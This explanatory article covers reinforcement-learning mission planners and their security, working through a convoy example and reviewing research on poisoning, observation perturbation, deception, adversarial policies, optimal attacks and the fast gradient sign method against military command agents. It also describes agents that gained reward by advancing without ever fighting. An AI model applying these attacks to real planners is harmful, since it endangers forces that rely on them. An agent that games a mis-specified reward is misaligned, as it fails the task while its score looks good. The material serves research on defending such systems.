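# Secure reinforcement learning for military mission planning under attack and deception

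## What is a learned mission planner, and how is it trained?

Mission planning turns an assigned objective into orders that specify which units go where, by which route, at what time, and what they do if the enemy appears. Armed forces have long done this with staffs and maps, and since the Second World War also with operations research, which uses mathematical optimisation to allocate scarce resources. A learned mission planner does part of this work using a rule that a computer has learned from experience, nearly all of it simulated. The technique is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. It helped produce the programs that beat the best human players at Go. In war, unlike in Go, the opponent can also falsify what the planner sees, corrupt the simulator it learns from, or study and exploit patterns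 in its behaviour. Researchers working on secure planners study how much harm such interference does and how far a defence can limit it.

In the US Army's Military Decision-Making Process, the staff analyses the mission, drafts several courses of action (COAs), wargames each against the enemy's likely responses, compares them, and makes a recommendation to the commander. A COA is a complete candidate plan that specifies which units do what, where, when and under what conditions. Small units have no such staff. A company commander or squad leader follows the shorter Troop Leading Procedures and may have only a few hours. Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, describes leaders at this level as having little help beyond their own training and that of their subordinates. *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning* (2025) reports that AI tools have reached the general staffs of the US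 Department of Defense, but that automation remains hard to deploy at scale at lower levels.

### A convoy, two roads and a sensor

A small invented problem shows what a planner has to learn. A supply convoy must reach a forward base by either a short road or a long one. The short road earns +10 if it is clear and −20 if an ambush waits on it, and the chance of an ambush is 0.1. The long road always earns +4 because it is safe but the supplies arrive late. A sensor watching the short road reports a real ambush 90 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when the road is clear.

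Reinforcement learning treats problems like this as Markov decision processes. Such a process has a set of states, the situations the world can be in, and a set of actions. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state once the planner has taken a given action in a given state. A reward function gives the score for each action in each state. The last ingredient is a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the world got there. The planner tries to maximise the expected value of the discounted return:

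G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Discounting hardly matters for the convoy, which makes a single choice, but in long missions it greatly reduces the weight of distant rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 per cent of its value, and one 1,000 steps away for about 0.004 per cent.

If the convoy commander could see the true state, the choice would be trivial and would earn 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 on average. But the commander sees only the sensor reading. A partially observed Markov decision process accounts for this by giving the planner an observation, which may differ from the true state, and specifying how likely each observation is in each state. The best the planner can do is hold a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible state, and update it by Bayes' rule as observations come in.

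If p is the believed chance of an ambush, the short road is worth 10(1 − p) − 20p, or 10 − 30p. This is more than the long road's 4 when p is below 0.2. Without a sensor, p is 0.1, so the short road is worth 7 and the convoy should take it.

Now add the sensor and count over 1,000 missions. An ambush waits in 100 of them, and the sensor reports 90 and misses 10. The road is clear in the other 900, and the sensor raises 90 false alarms. So there are 180 alarms, and only half of them are real. Even with a sensor this good, an alarm means no more than an even chance of ambush, because ambushes are rare. An even chance is still far above 0.2: the short road is now worth −5, and the convoy should go the long way. In the 820 missions without an alarm the chance of an ambush falls to about 0.012, and the short road is worth about 9.63. Following the sensor therefore earns

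(180 × 4 + 810 × 10 − 10 × 20) / 1,000 = 8.62

on average, 1.62 more than the convoy could earn without it.

A policy is a rule that turns what the planner observes into an action, such as "take the long road after an alarm, otherwise the short one." With two possible observations and two roads, there are only four fixed policies. Following the sensor, as in this example, earns 8.62, always taking the short road earns 7, always taking the long road earns 4, and taking the short road after an alarm but the long one otherwise earns 2.38.

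### How the rule is learned

Anyone who knows the probabilities can solve the convoy problem on paper. A real mission has far too many states for that, and nobody can write down its transition probabilities. The learner therefore trains in a simulator, where it plays missions, receives scores, and has to find a good policy from that experience alone.

Most methods lean on a value function, an estimate of the return the planner can expect from a given state onwards. Under the best possible policy the values satisfy an equation that Richard Bellman formulated in the 1950s:

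V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

In words, a state's value is the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. A program can start with random guesses for V and, after each simulated step, correct them if the reward plus the discounted value of the next state differs from its prediction. In the convoy problem, the same method applied to each combination of observation and road would settle near −5 for the short road after an alarm and 9.63 for the short road after silence. In larger problems, a neural network, which is a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, replaces the table of values, and a second network usually represents the policy.

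Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is one widely used way to train the policy network. In each round, the current policy plays a batch of missions, and the program compares the result of each decision with the value function's prediction. The difference is the action's advantage. The program then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative advantage less probable. Once an action's probability has moved by a set fraction, commonly 20 per cent, moving it further brings no benefit in that round. For example, if a convoy policy takes the short road after half of all alarms and this turns out worse than predicted, the policy would lower that share to about 40 per cent, then play new missions before lowering it again.

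That caution matters because the policy generates its own training data. One overly large step can cause what researchers call learning collapse, in which a bad policy gathers mostly useless experience and has trouble recovering.

The sensor's 90 per cent accuracy was a property of the simulator, and the finished convoy policy contains no entry for it. The policy is still good only where the sensor is that accurate.

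### What the prototypes could do

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, built an early planner of this kind at RAND, a US research institute. They connected open-source learning software to a standard Department of Defense combat simulator and trained groups of aircraft on highly simplified missions against enemy air defences. The aircraft learned to cooperate, with strike aircraft exploiting the effect of jammers or decoys on a surface-to-air missile site. But the simpler learning algorithms were inefficient and prone to collapse, and the team judged PPO a step in the right direction because it limits the size of each update. They also could not say how computing time would grow from their small cases to realistic ones with dozens of aircraft and dozens of missile sites.

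A learned mission planner has to train in simulation because very few real missions have been flown against air defences, and virtually all of them succeeded. The planner also needs many examples of failure. The simulator supplies these, but simulated combat differs from real combat.

*Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a RAND study by Scholl, Briggs and colleagues (2024), compared reinforcement learning with an optimisation approach from operations research on a common air force task, routing a group of aircraft through defended airspace. Reinforcement learning typically produced worse plans. The researchers did not find this surprising, since operations research is designed for well-posed optimisation problems. However, the optimiser solves a static problem, so its plan is out of date if a missile battery appears where none was assumed, whereas a trained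 policy can respond at once.

Because of that difference, they recommend using reinforcement learning for now to reroute uncrewed aircraft within seconds when a threat appears, with human operators reviewing the result. The quick route may be second-rate, but it gives the operators time to make a better plan by their usual methods. Rerouting aircraft is a much smaller job than planning a campaign, and the evidence for the recommendation comes from a model of one type of mission.

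In an earlier RAND study, *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021) warned against reading too much into success at games. They compared military command processes with the games on which researchers develop AI systems and found them very different. They noted that many command processes need capabilities that the available systems lacked, such as robustness and assuredness. They expected that hybrids of several methods would be necessary.

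AGAMOTTO, which Corbett is developing at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, applies reinforcement learning at the bottom of the hierarchy, where leaders have the least help. It links the Tactical Assault Kit, a mapping and planning tool that US forces use widely, to a combat simulator built on a commercial game engine. The system can either replay a leader's own plan or look for a better COA by training an agent (a program that learns by acting) on the terrain and enemy positions the leader expects. Replay worked at squad scale, where a simulated squad followed the route its leader had drawn.

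Corbett tested the second mode on one scenario, in which a squad of about ten soldiers attacks an enemy squad of similar size in Razish, a mock village at the National Training Center in California. Both sides carry small arms. There are no vehicles, artillery or aircraft, and soldiers cannot take cover inside buildings. The agent observes only its own coordinates and the expected coordinates of its objective. It receives +5 for destroying the enemy squad, -5 for losing the friendly squad, +0.45 for each enemy death and -0.50 for each friendly death. It also receives tiny rewards along the way, mainly +0.002 for each decision that brings the squad closer to the enemy. An episode lasts at most 5,000 steps.

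Because a squad in the field cannot count on a data centre, Corbett trained the planner on a single graphics processor in a desktop computer costing $4,000 to $5,000, and required an answer within six hours. The learning method was soft actor-critic, which, unlike PPO, stores and reuses old experience. It also rewards the policy for varying its choices, which encourages exploration. The simulation ran at 50 times normal speed. Corbett trained a baseline version and four variants, each with one change: no curiosity bonus (an extra reward for exploring unfamiliar situations), a lower learning rate, a shorter horizon, or no rewards for individual deaths.

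| Training run | Enemy killed per episode | Friendly losses per episode | Average reward, second half of training | Training time (minutes, rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter horizon | 0 | 0 | 8.66 | 212 |
| No curiosity bonus | 0 | 0 | 8.20 | 155 |
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 7.75 | 229 |
| No rewards for individual deaths | 1 | 0.5 | 2.04 | 211 |
| Lower learning rate | 0 | 1 | 1.77 | 209 |

All five runs finished within the time limit, but none produced a squad that could do its job. In the three highest-scoring runs, nobody on either side was killed. Corbett attributes the failures to the agents settling early on paths that were better than similar ones but far from the best.

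The reward figures suggest that a squad could score about as well by advancing for the whole episode and never fighting as it could by winning. Without a kill, the only listed way to gain points is to keep moving closer to the enemy, which can earn at most 5,000 × 0.002 = 10 over a full episode. A perfect victory over ten soldiers earns 5 + 10 × 0.45 = 9.5, plus whatever the approach earned, and then the episode ends. Discounting makes fighting even less attractive. At the γ of 0.99 used in these runs, a victory 1,000 steps away is worth about 0.0004 now, less than a single step forward. If this reading is right, the agents did roughly what they were rewarded for, and longer training would not have fixed the problem. Zhang and colleagues had cautioned in 2020 that reward functions can change an agent's behaviour drastically and in unexpected ways.

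Corbett concludes that reinforcement learning alone is probably not enough to generate COAs for tactical leaders in real time, and proposes starting from the leader's own plan, which every mission already has. One method, generative adversarial imitation learning, trains a second network to distinguish the leader's moves from the agent's and rewards the agent when its moves are classified as the leader's. This copies the plan but ignores the mission score. The other method, advantage-weighted actor-critic, gives more weight to moves that turned out better than expected, so it can keep the good parts of the plan and improve the rest. Corbett has tested neither method in AGAMOTTO.

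### What armed forces use now

The planning software that armed forces have adopted looks rather different from these prototypes. The most prominent example is the Maven Smart System, built by the US company Palantir. American combatant commands were already using it heavily to share and analyse planning data when NATO's operational headquarters chose it for military planning (Breaking Defense, *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension*, 2025). NATO's version reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026 (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*, 2026). It is accredited for classified networks and authorised for real missions as well as exercises, according to Rozouvan in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. In October 2026 the US Marine Corps opened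 Maven to all its commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026).

Public sources are vague about the AI in the Maven Smart System. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025) mentions only "a wide range of artificial intelligence applications". AFCEA, an association for military communications professionals, reported on a 2026 speech about the system by Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's Task Force Maven. He gave "frontier models, machine learning, regression models" as examples of AI. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models, chiefly large language models, which learn to generate text by training on enormous amounts of it. His remark suggests that Maven uses them, but he was not giving a technical specification. Neither account mentions reinforcement learning.

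Thunderforge, a US project for planning at the level of a whole theatre of war, is a clearer example. Corbett describes it as using large language models together with battle management systems such as Lattice, made by the defence company Anduril. The French Army has also built its own language model for staff officers, called Berthier, according to Ruitenberg (2026), in *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*. In November 2026, NATO operators built and deployed AI agents during an exercise with help from OpenAI, according to Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*.

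Developers of large language models commonly use reinforcement learning too, with rewards from human ratings or from tasks whose answers a computer can check. But the resulting models are not learned planners in the sense of the convoy or AGAMOTTO, whose policies come from playing missions and keeping what scored well.

No fielded mission planner of that second sort is publicly known. One may exist in secret, and some announcements give too little detail to tell. For example, NATO uses a tool called DINO SAAR for air-to-air refuelling, but NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Three ACT Initiatives Turning Innovation into Operational Capability* (2026) does not describe its method. The US Air Force has also tested trained agents in a project called Have Remy, which Aerospace America described, but those agents learned to evade missiles, which involves controlling one aircraft rather than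 planning a mission.

Part of the reason may be that a policy fits its training problem so closely. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, point out that reinforcement learning usually needs its states, actions and rewards fixed in advance, and the resulting policies may cope badly with a new platform, different weapon parameters or another deployment. They built a planner from language models and tested its plans in a combat simulator. Zhang and colleagues had been more hopeful, expecting trained algorithms to handle changes in the number and location of assets fairly easily. For the US Department of Defense, Bunch, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems*, recommended starting with narrow applications to smaller problems, as a less risky way to build towards broader ones.

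## Where can an opponent interfere with a learned planner?

Whether a planner is secure depends on what its opponent can do. A threat model describes what the opponent can change, what it knows and what it wants. Some attacks on the convoy planner require breaking into a military network, while others require only a few soldiers and a decoy.

### From the simulator to the road

If an intruder lowers the chance of an ambush in the convoy's simulator from one in ten to one in a hundred, an alarm in the simulator will mean only about an 8 per cent chance of ambush. That is too low to justify the long road, so the planner learns to ignore the sensor. To poison training in this way, the attacker has to alter the simulator, the rewards, the stored experience or the training code, which usually requires a cyber intrusion or a compromised supplier. A physical decoy may also work. AGAMOTTO trains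 on the enemy positions that a squad leader expects, so a decoy that fools the leader beforehand would end up in the simulator.

Once the planner is in use, it receives sensor reports over a network, where an intruder could delete a real alarm and send the convoy into the ambush. At RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues studied this problem for AI that searches sensor data for hidden targets. Their report, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), points out that an enemy must get inside the network to alter the data, and could also launch more destructive attacks from there. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) likewise argues that, for someone with cyber access, ordinary cyber attacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematically crafted inputs. Protecting the incoming data is therefore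 largely a matter of general computer security. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) expects the US Air Force to depend on cyber defences to keep attackers from reaching its training and test data or querying its models.

An enemy outside the network can still change what the sensor sees. It can camouflage the ambush party to avoid setting off an alarm, or park a decoy vehicle by an empty road to cause a false one. Both require physical access to the area and some idea of what triggers the sensor. Fooling a sensor this way can be difficult in practice. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues used complete knowledge of an image-recognition system to design printed patterns that would stop it from detecting a vehicle. Detection fell to nearly zero when they inserted the patterns digitally, but when they attached them to a real Jeep and filmed it from a drone,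 the patterns stopped working above about 100 feet.

Electronic warfare falls between cyber and physical attack. For instance, an enemy with a transmitter in range can send a false satellite-navigation signal to the convoy's receiver without needing a password. DARPA (2025), the US military's advanced research agency, treats electronic warfare as a separate route of attack, alongside physical, cyber and "adversarial AI" techniques.

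The enemy can also attack without touching the sensor, by behaving in ways the planner never met in training. The long road was always safe in the simulator, so the convoy policy would not have learned how to respond to an ambush there. This attack requires only a presence on the battlefield. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied this threat model in *Adversarial Policies*, using simulated contests between robots. Their attacker controls the opposing robot and can influence what the victim observes only by moving that robot's body. The attacker may not even have to take part in the contest. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it acts through bystanders that have no direct part in the victim's task. On a public road, these could be lorries that look like ordinary traffic.

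After the planner chooses a road, its order still has to reach the drivers. An attacker with access to the command system or the radio link could change "long road" to "short road", and the convoy would drive into the ambush even though the sensor and the policy both worked properly.

Finally, the enemy may know what the planner will do. If it steals the trained network through a cyber intrusion, it can run a copy and see which road the policy chooses after each reading. It could also learn this by watching the convoys from a hill. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π*s*, class such information-gathering as a passive attack because it does not disturb the system. The harm comes when the enemy uses the information. For example, if it knows that an alarm sends convoys down the long road, it can set off the sensor with a decoy and wait for them there.

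### Altered data, staged scenes and unfamiliar situations

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort attacks by whether they change the state, action, reward or model, and find that most change the state. State attacks can tamper with either the agent's observations or its surroundings, and these call for quite different defences in a military planner.

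The convoy planner might receive an alarm even though the short road is clear. If an intruder inserted the alarm into the network, the attack is a perturbation, meaning that someone altered the data on its way to the planner. Parking a decoy by the road to trigger the alarm is deception, because the sensor works and its message arrives intact, but the staged scene leads the planner to the wrong result.

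Novelty can make a planner fail even when its inputs are accurate. Suppose a flood has washed away part of the short road, which never happened in the simulator. The sensor correctly reports no ambush, and the policy sends the convoy towards the water.

An investigator could tell these cases apart afterwards by comparing what the sensor recorded with what the planner received, and then comparing both with the actual road. In a perturbation, the planner's input differs from the sensor's record. In deception, the two match but give a false picture of the road. In the flood, both match the road, and the fault is in what the policy learned to do. By this test, a false navigation signal resembles deception, because the receiver accurately records a signal that the enemy made up.

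In the doctrine of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, military deception aims to make an adversary act, or fail to act, in a way that helps one's own mission. Those planning it ask whether the target will see the staged event, what it will conclude, and what it will then do. For a learned planner, these questions correspond to its observation, its belief and its action. Some deceptions contain hardly anything false. A feint, according to the definition that The Lightning Press reproduces from the same doctrine, is an offensive action that misleads the adversary about where or when the main attack will come. It involves real contact, so every report of it could be accurate.

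Cryptographically signing the sensor's messages would expose most tampering on the network, but not a decoy, because the sensor would sign an alarm triggered by a decoy like any other. A second sensor of a different type might detect the decoy as fake, but would not help if an intruder could rewrite both feeds. Neither measure would have kept the convoy out of the flood.

A detector that warns of unfamiliar observations might help with some kinds of novelty, but good deception produces familiar observations. The convoy planner received an alarm in 180 of every 1,000 training missions, so one more would not look unusual. The detector would also have missed the flood, because the planner's only observation was silence, which was common in training. It could only have detected the flood from some other reading, such as the water level.

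A planner that asks for help when it is unsure has a similar gap. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of a US Army manual, deception can increase an adversary's uncertainty or reduce it so that the adversary confidently makes a mistake. False alarms on both roads would leave the convoy planner unsure and might prompt it to ask for help, but a well-hidden ambush would leave it confident that the short road was clear.

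Experiments also suggest that a planner that copes with unfamiliar behaviour can still be vulnerable to attack. Gleave and colleagues tested their victims against opponents that moved randomly or stayed still, neither of which the victims had met in training. These opponents won less than 1 per cent of the time in two of the games, but 30 to 50 per cent in a penalty shoot-out. Opponents trained to beat the victims did far better. Gleave and colleagues concluded that most victims could handle unfamiliar observations unless someone had optimised those observations to cause harm.

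### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attacker can read the planner's trained network. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses a broader definition that also includes knowledge of the training data and the network's design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the system but may be able to give it inputs and see how it responds. In the convoy example, the thief with a copy of the policy is a white-box attacker, and the observer on the hill is a black-box attacker. NIST calls the many cases in between grey-box, such as an attacker who knows the network's design but not its trained numbers.

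Keeping a model's design and training data secret is a weak defence. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues tested this on a small image classifier that labelled 73 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly. A white-box attack, which uses full knowledge of the network, cut this to 8 per cent. An attacker who had neither the training data nor the correct design still cut it to 18 per cent by developing the attack on a substitute network. Zhang and colleagues warn that the figures will vary between systems, and a picture classifier is far simpler than a mission planner. But attacks also transfer between game-playing policies. Behzadan and Munir report that more than 70 per cent of the false inputs they crafted against one policy also worked on another.

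Attackers also differ in their aims. An untargeted attack tries to make the planner do badly in any way, while a targeted attack tries to make it do something specific, such as sending every convoy down the long road so that supplies arrive late. Behzadan and Munir describe a multi-step targeted attack called "enchanting", which plans a series of false observations to lure an agent to a state the attacker has chosen. Such an attack might lead a convoy to a particular bridge through a series of turns that each looked sensible.

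### Computing the best attack

For a fixed policy, finding the most harmful series of interventions is a reinforcement learning problem of the same kind used to train the planner.

An attacker can treat a planner with a fixed policy as part of the environment because, like weather or terrain, it responds according to set probabilities. The attacker then faces a Markov decision process in which its interventions are the actions and the harm they do is the reward.

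Consider an attacker who makes the planner see a false state s† when the true state is s. If π(a | s†) is the chance that the planner chooses action a when it sees s†, the attacker's best possible result from state s satisfies

W(s) = max over s† in B(s) of Σ π(a | s†) [ −R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) W(s′) ]

where the first sum runs over the planner's actions and the second over the possible next states. This is Bellman's equation again, with the planner's reward R turned negative. The set B(s) contains the false states the attacker can present in s without being caught or attempting the impossible. The planner reacts to the false state, but the world responds according to the true one.

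The convoy makes only one choice, so the attacker can work out the answer by hand. Assume the convoy follows its sensor and the attacker can rewrite the readings.

| What the attacker does | What the convoy does | Convoy's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the readings alone | Follows the true readings | 8.62 |
| Removes every alarm | Always takes the short road | 7 |
| Reports an alarm every time | Always takes the long road | 4 |
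| Reverses every reading | Takes the short road after a true alarm, otherwise the long one | 2.38 |
| Reports silence if an ambush is waiting and an alarm if the road is clear | Drives into every ambush and otherwise takes the long road | 1.6 |

An attacker who sees only the readings has the first four options, which produce the four fixed policies the convoy could have chosen, so rewriting the readings amounts to picking the convoy's policy. The last option also requires knowing whether an ambush is waiting, which the enemy who laid it knows. That option leaves the convoy worse off than ignoring the sensor and always taking the long road would. A targeted attacker who only wanted convoys on the long road would choose the third option, and the convoy would still earn 4.

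The damage depends heavily on how the attacker can alter the alarms. Against an enemy who knows where the ambushes are, the convoy earns 6.46 if the enemy can only delete alarms and 3.76 if it can only insert them. The convoy loses 24 points from a deleted alarm and only 6 from an inserted one, but insertion does more damage overall because the road is usually clear, which gives the enemy nine times as many opportunities to insert an alarm as to delete one.

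In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) extended this reasoning to attackers who can change the state, the observation, the action, the reward, or any combination of them. They divide each time step into four stages and let the attacker make one kind of change at each. This produces a larger Markov decision process, which they call a meta-MDP, whose best policy is the best attack. Its discount factor is the fourth root of the original, so that a full time step still discounts by γ. The attacker's reward can be the victim's loss, for an untargeted attack, or a point for each action that matches a chosen policy, for a targeted one. Changing the rewards of a planner that has stopped learning would not alter its plans, so reward attacks matter mainly during training.

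One example of the method uses a grid of 100 squares, some filled with lava. An agent had 20 steps to cross from one corner to the opposite one, with a penalty of 20 for each step into lava, and scored 3 when nobody interfered. The attacker could act only in two unguarded regions. Changing the agent's actions reduced its score to −160, and giving it a false position reduced it to −100. Physically moving the agent did the least damage, reducing the score to 0, because the agent still observed its true position and left the lava at once.

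Other researchers had reached the same reduction for particular kinds of attack. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) proves that a worst attacker exists for any fixed policy, within set limits on false observations. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) trains such an attacker as a neural network with ordinary reinforcement learning, although this approximation may fall short of the true worst case. Gleave and colleagues apply the idea to an opponent's behaviour, because fixing the victim's policy turns a two-player game into a one-player problem. They solved it with PPO in less than 3 per cent of the time steps used to train the victims, and without seeing inside the victims' networks.

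McMahan and colleagues prove that the time needed to compute the best attack, or the number of trials needed to learn it, grows only polynomially with the size of the environment and the victim's policy. Computer scientists consider that efficient, but a realistic mission has so many possible states that even polynomial growth can make the attack impractical. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that learning the best way to alter an agent's actions can take more resources than some applications allow. An attacker without a copy of the planner or a good simulator would have to learn from real convoys, which might change their habits after the first ambush.

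The result also assumes that the planner's policy stays fixed while the attacker studies it. Gleave and colleagues consider this realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then freeze it to keep retraining from introducing new faults. The meta-MDP attacker must also see the state, observation, action and reward at each step in real time, and few enemies could see that much of a military planner.

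How much of this an enemy could do in the field is still unclear. According to DARPA, most demonstrations of attacks on AI took place in laboratories, where researchers had complete control of the data and access to the system's internals. DARPA's SABER programme is building a team to attack military AI under more realistic conditions. The team will receive different amounts of information about its targets, to show how much an attacker's access matters. Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems were taking part by March 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). The targets are autonomous ground and aerial systems, so even good results from SABER will provide little direct evidence about mission planners.

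## How much damage do false observations do?

Two published studies have tested attacks on learned planners in settings that resemble military planning, one in a simulated ground battle and the other in a network defence game. Both used the fast gradient sign method, a quick way to find the small changes to an input that will do the most harm. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced it as an attack on image classifiers in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

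### Computing a harmful change

When a network learns, the training program works out how the network's error would change if each of its adjustable numbers rose slightly, then shifts those numbers to reduce the error. An attacker can leave the network alone and do the same calculation for the input, shifting it to increase the error:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the true input, x′ is the false one, θ is the network's trained parameters, y is the correct answer, and J measures the error. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives how quickly the error changes as each input number increases. The attacker uses only the gradient's signs, moving every input number by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the error. The attacker must have a copy of the network to calculate the gradient, so this is a white-box attack.

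Suppose a convoy planning program takes an aerial picture of 10,000 pixels as input. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and chooses the short road if the total is positive. For this picture the total is −1, so the convoy should go the long way. An attacker then changes every pixel by 0.02, raising those with positive weights and lowering those with negative ones. Each change adds only 0.0002 to the total, but all 10,000 together add 2. The total becomes +1, and the program chooses the short road. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.02.

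Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they, too, behave much like weighted sums. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) casts doubt on this explanation, reporting that networks are less like weighted sums in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The method still works well. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to make one network misread 89.4 per cent of a set of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers.

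A picture of a digit has a correct label, but nobody knows the correct order at each moment of a battle. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, avoided this problem by assuming that the policy is good and treating its most probable action as the correct one. If a policy gives the long road a probability of 90 per cent, the attacker sets the label y to 100 per cent long road and changes the input in the direction that makes that choice less likely.

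To attack deep Q-networks (DQNs), Huang and colleagues also had to convert the networks' action values into probabilities. A DQN always takes the action with the highest estimated value, so a tiny change in the input usually leaves its choice unchanged, and the gradient is zero. They used the probabilities only to compute the attack.

Huang and colleagues tested the attack on four Atari games. In many cases an ε of 0.001 cut the score by half or more. A change that small disappears when a computer stores the picture with the standard 256 levels of brightness, so the attacker would have to alter the numbers just before they entered the network. They also let the attacker concentrate the change on a few pixels. In Pong, this drew a fake ball below the real one and the policy missed the real ball, which is close to what a decoy does.

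The method pushes the policy away from its highest-ranked action at one moment without considering what happens next, whereas the optimal attacker of McMahan and colleagues plans for the whole mission. It therefore usually does less than the maximum possible damage, and may even help the victim if the highest-ranked action was a mistake. *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a two-step remedy, tested in the strategy game StarCraft II. The attacker first learns which actions would hurt the victim's team, then uses gradients to craft observations that make the victim take them.

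### A simulated task force under attack

*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues, 2023) applied the fast gradient sign method to agents that command a whole force. The team from Purdue University and the US Army Research Laboratory used a version of StarCraft II with military symbols, maps based on real terrain, and units whose speed, range and firepower approximate real equipment.

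There were two scenarios. In TigerClaw, which Army experts wrote, an armoured BlueForce must cross a dry riverbed with only two usable crossing points and defeat the RedForce defending the area. In NTC, named after the National Training Center, the BlueForce defends Fort Irwin against a RedForce that searches for the BlueForce.

The agent commands five groups: aviation, mechanised infantry, mortars, scouts and tanks. It orders each in turn to do nothing or to attack towards one of nine areas of the map. It observes a 256 × 256 pixel map image and 287 numbers describing details such as each unit's type, health and position. It gains 10 points for each enemy unit destroyed and loses 10 for each of its own. In TigerClaw, it also gains 10 points for each unit that crosses the riverbed and loses 10 for each that retreats.

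Dabholkar and colleagues trained some agents with PPO and others with A3C, an older method in which many copies of the agent gather experience in parallel. PPO training took about 134,000 simulated battles and A3C about 376,000. An attacker who could read the trained network then altered the observations before they reached the agent, and the team recorded 100 battles at each setting.

In most cases the median reward fell steeply even when no input number changed by more than 0.05 or 0.08. Larger changes did more harm, but each further increase added less, and Dabholkar and colleagues judged 0.1 the best compromise between damage and concealment. At that level, the PPO agent's aviation in TigerClaw, which they considered critical to winning, ended the battle with 2 per cent of its health, while the enemy's aviation kept 77 per cent.

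Without interference, the BlueForce destroyed most of the enemy in the first 100 steps. Under attack, the agent spent much of the first 50 steps sending units to parts of the map with no enemy, and the RedForce later destroyed those units. Some units moved back and forth around one spot.

In NTC, the attack led the BlueForce to withdraw towards the bottom of the map instead of pursuing the enemy as it normally did. Because it avoided the battle, it lost only slightly more than usual, so friendly casualties alone would hardly have revealed the attack. The RedForce survived in much better health.

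The outcome of a single battle was hard to predict, especially with small perturbations, where rewards varied widely between battles. An attacker who needed to ruin a particular operation would have had to make larger, more visible changes.

Dabholkar and colleagues also attacked the map image and the numeric data separately. At small values of ε, altering only the image lowered the reward about as much as altering both, while altering only the numeric data did little. They point out that the image is the larger input and holds the terrain and the troops' positions. Its size matters a great deal under these rules because the attacker may change every input number by ε, and the image contains 65,536 numbers, about 228 times as many as the numeric data. The result doesn't justify leaving the numeric reports unprotected, since nobody tested a large change to one important number.

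It is also hard to see how an enemy would carry out the image attack in the field. A command system draws its map from unit reports and sensor tracks, and no set of false reports would produce a faint pattern across all 65,536 pixels. The attacker would have to alter the finished image inside the computer. The team also did not test random noise of the same size. That test would have shown how much of the damage came from the attacker's calculation rather than from bad data of any kind. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes random noise among its attacks for this purpose.

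The RedForce followed a fixed script and did nothing to exploit the confusion. A real enemy that had caused it would probably be ready to take advantage, so the experiment may understate the danger. But it may also overstate it, because the agent's orders went straight to the troops, and a staff officer might well have questioned an order that kept a unit driving in circles.

### Agents that seemed to resist

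One agent, the A3C agent in TigerClaw, kept most of its reward even when ε was above 0.1. It also scored much lower than the PPO agent without an attack, so A3C may have made it robust, or it may simply have been badly trained.

Dabholkar and colleagues trained a new PPO agent for only 1 million time steps, against about 40 million for the full version, so that it scored about as well as the weak A3C agent. Both weak agents resisted the attack, giving nearly the same orders with or without it. The team then picked 10,000 random points within 0.1 of a single observation. For most of these points, the two weak networks gave almost the same answer as for the original observation. The fully trained PPO agent was more sensitive to these small changes.

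This result may reflect the attack as much as the agents. The fast gradient sign method relies on the slope of the network's output, so it works poorly where the output is flat, although a more thorough search might still find a harmful input nearby. The 10,000 random points do not rule that out, because random changes are weak for the same reason that they hardly changed the convoy's total. *ARB4WM* (2026), a set of robustness tests for agents that learn an internal model of their surroundings, notes that apparent robustness can depend strongly on how researchers test for it.

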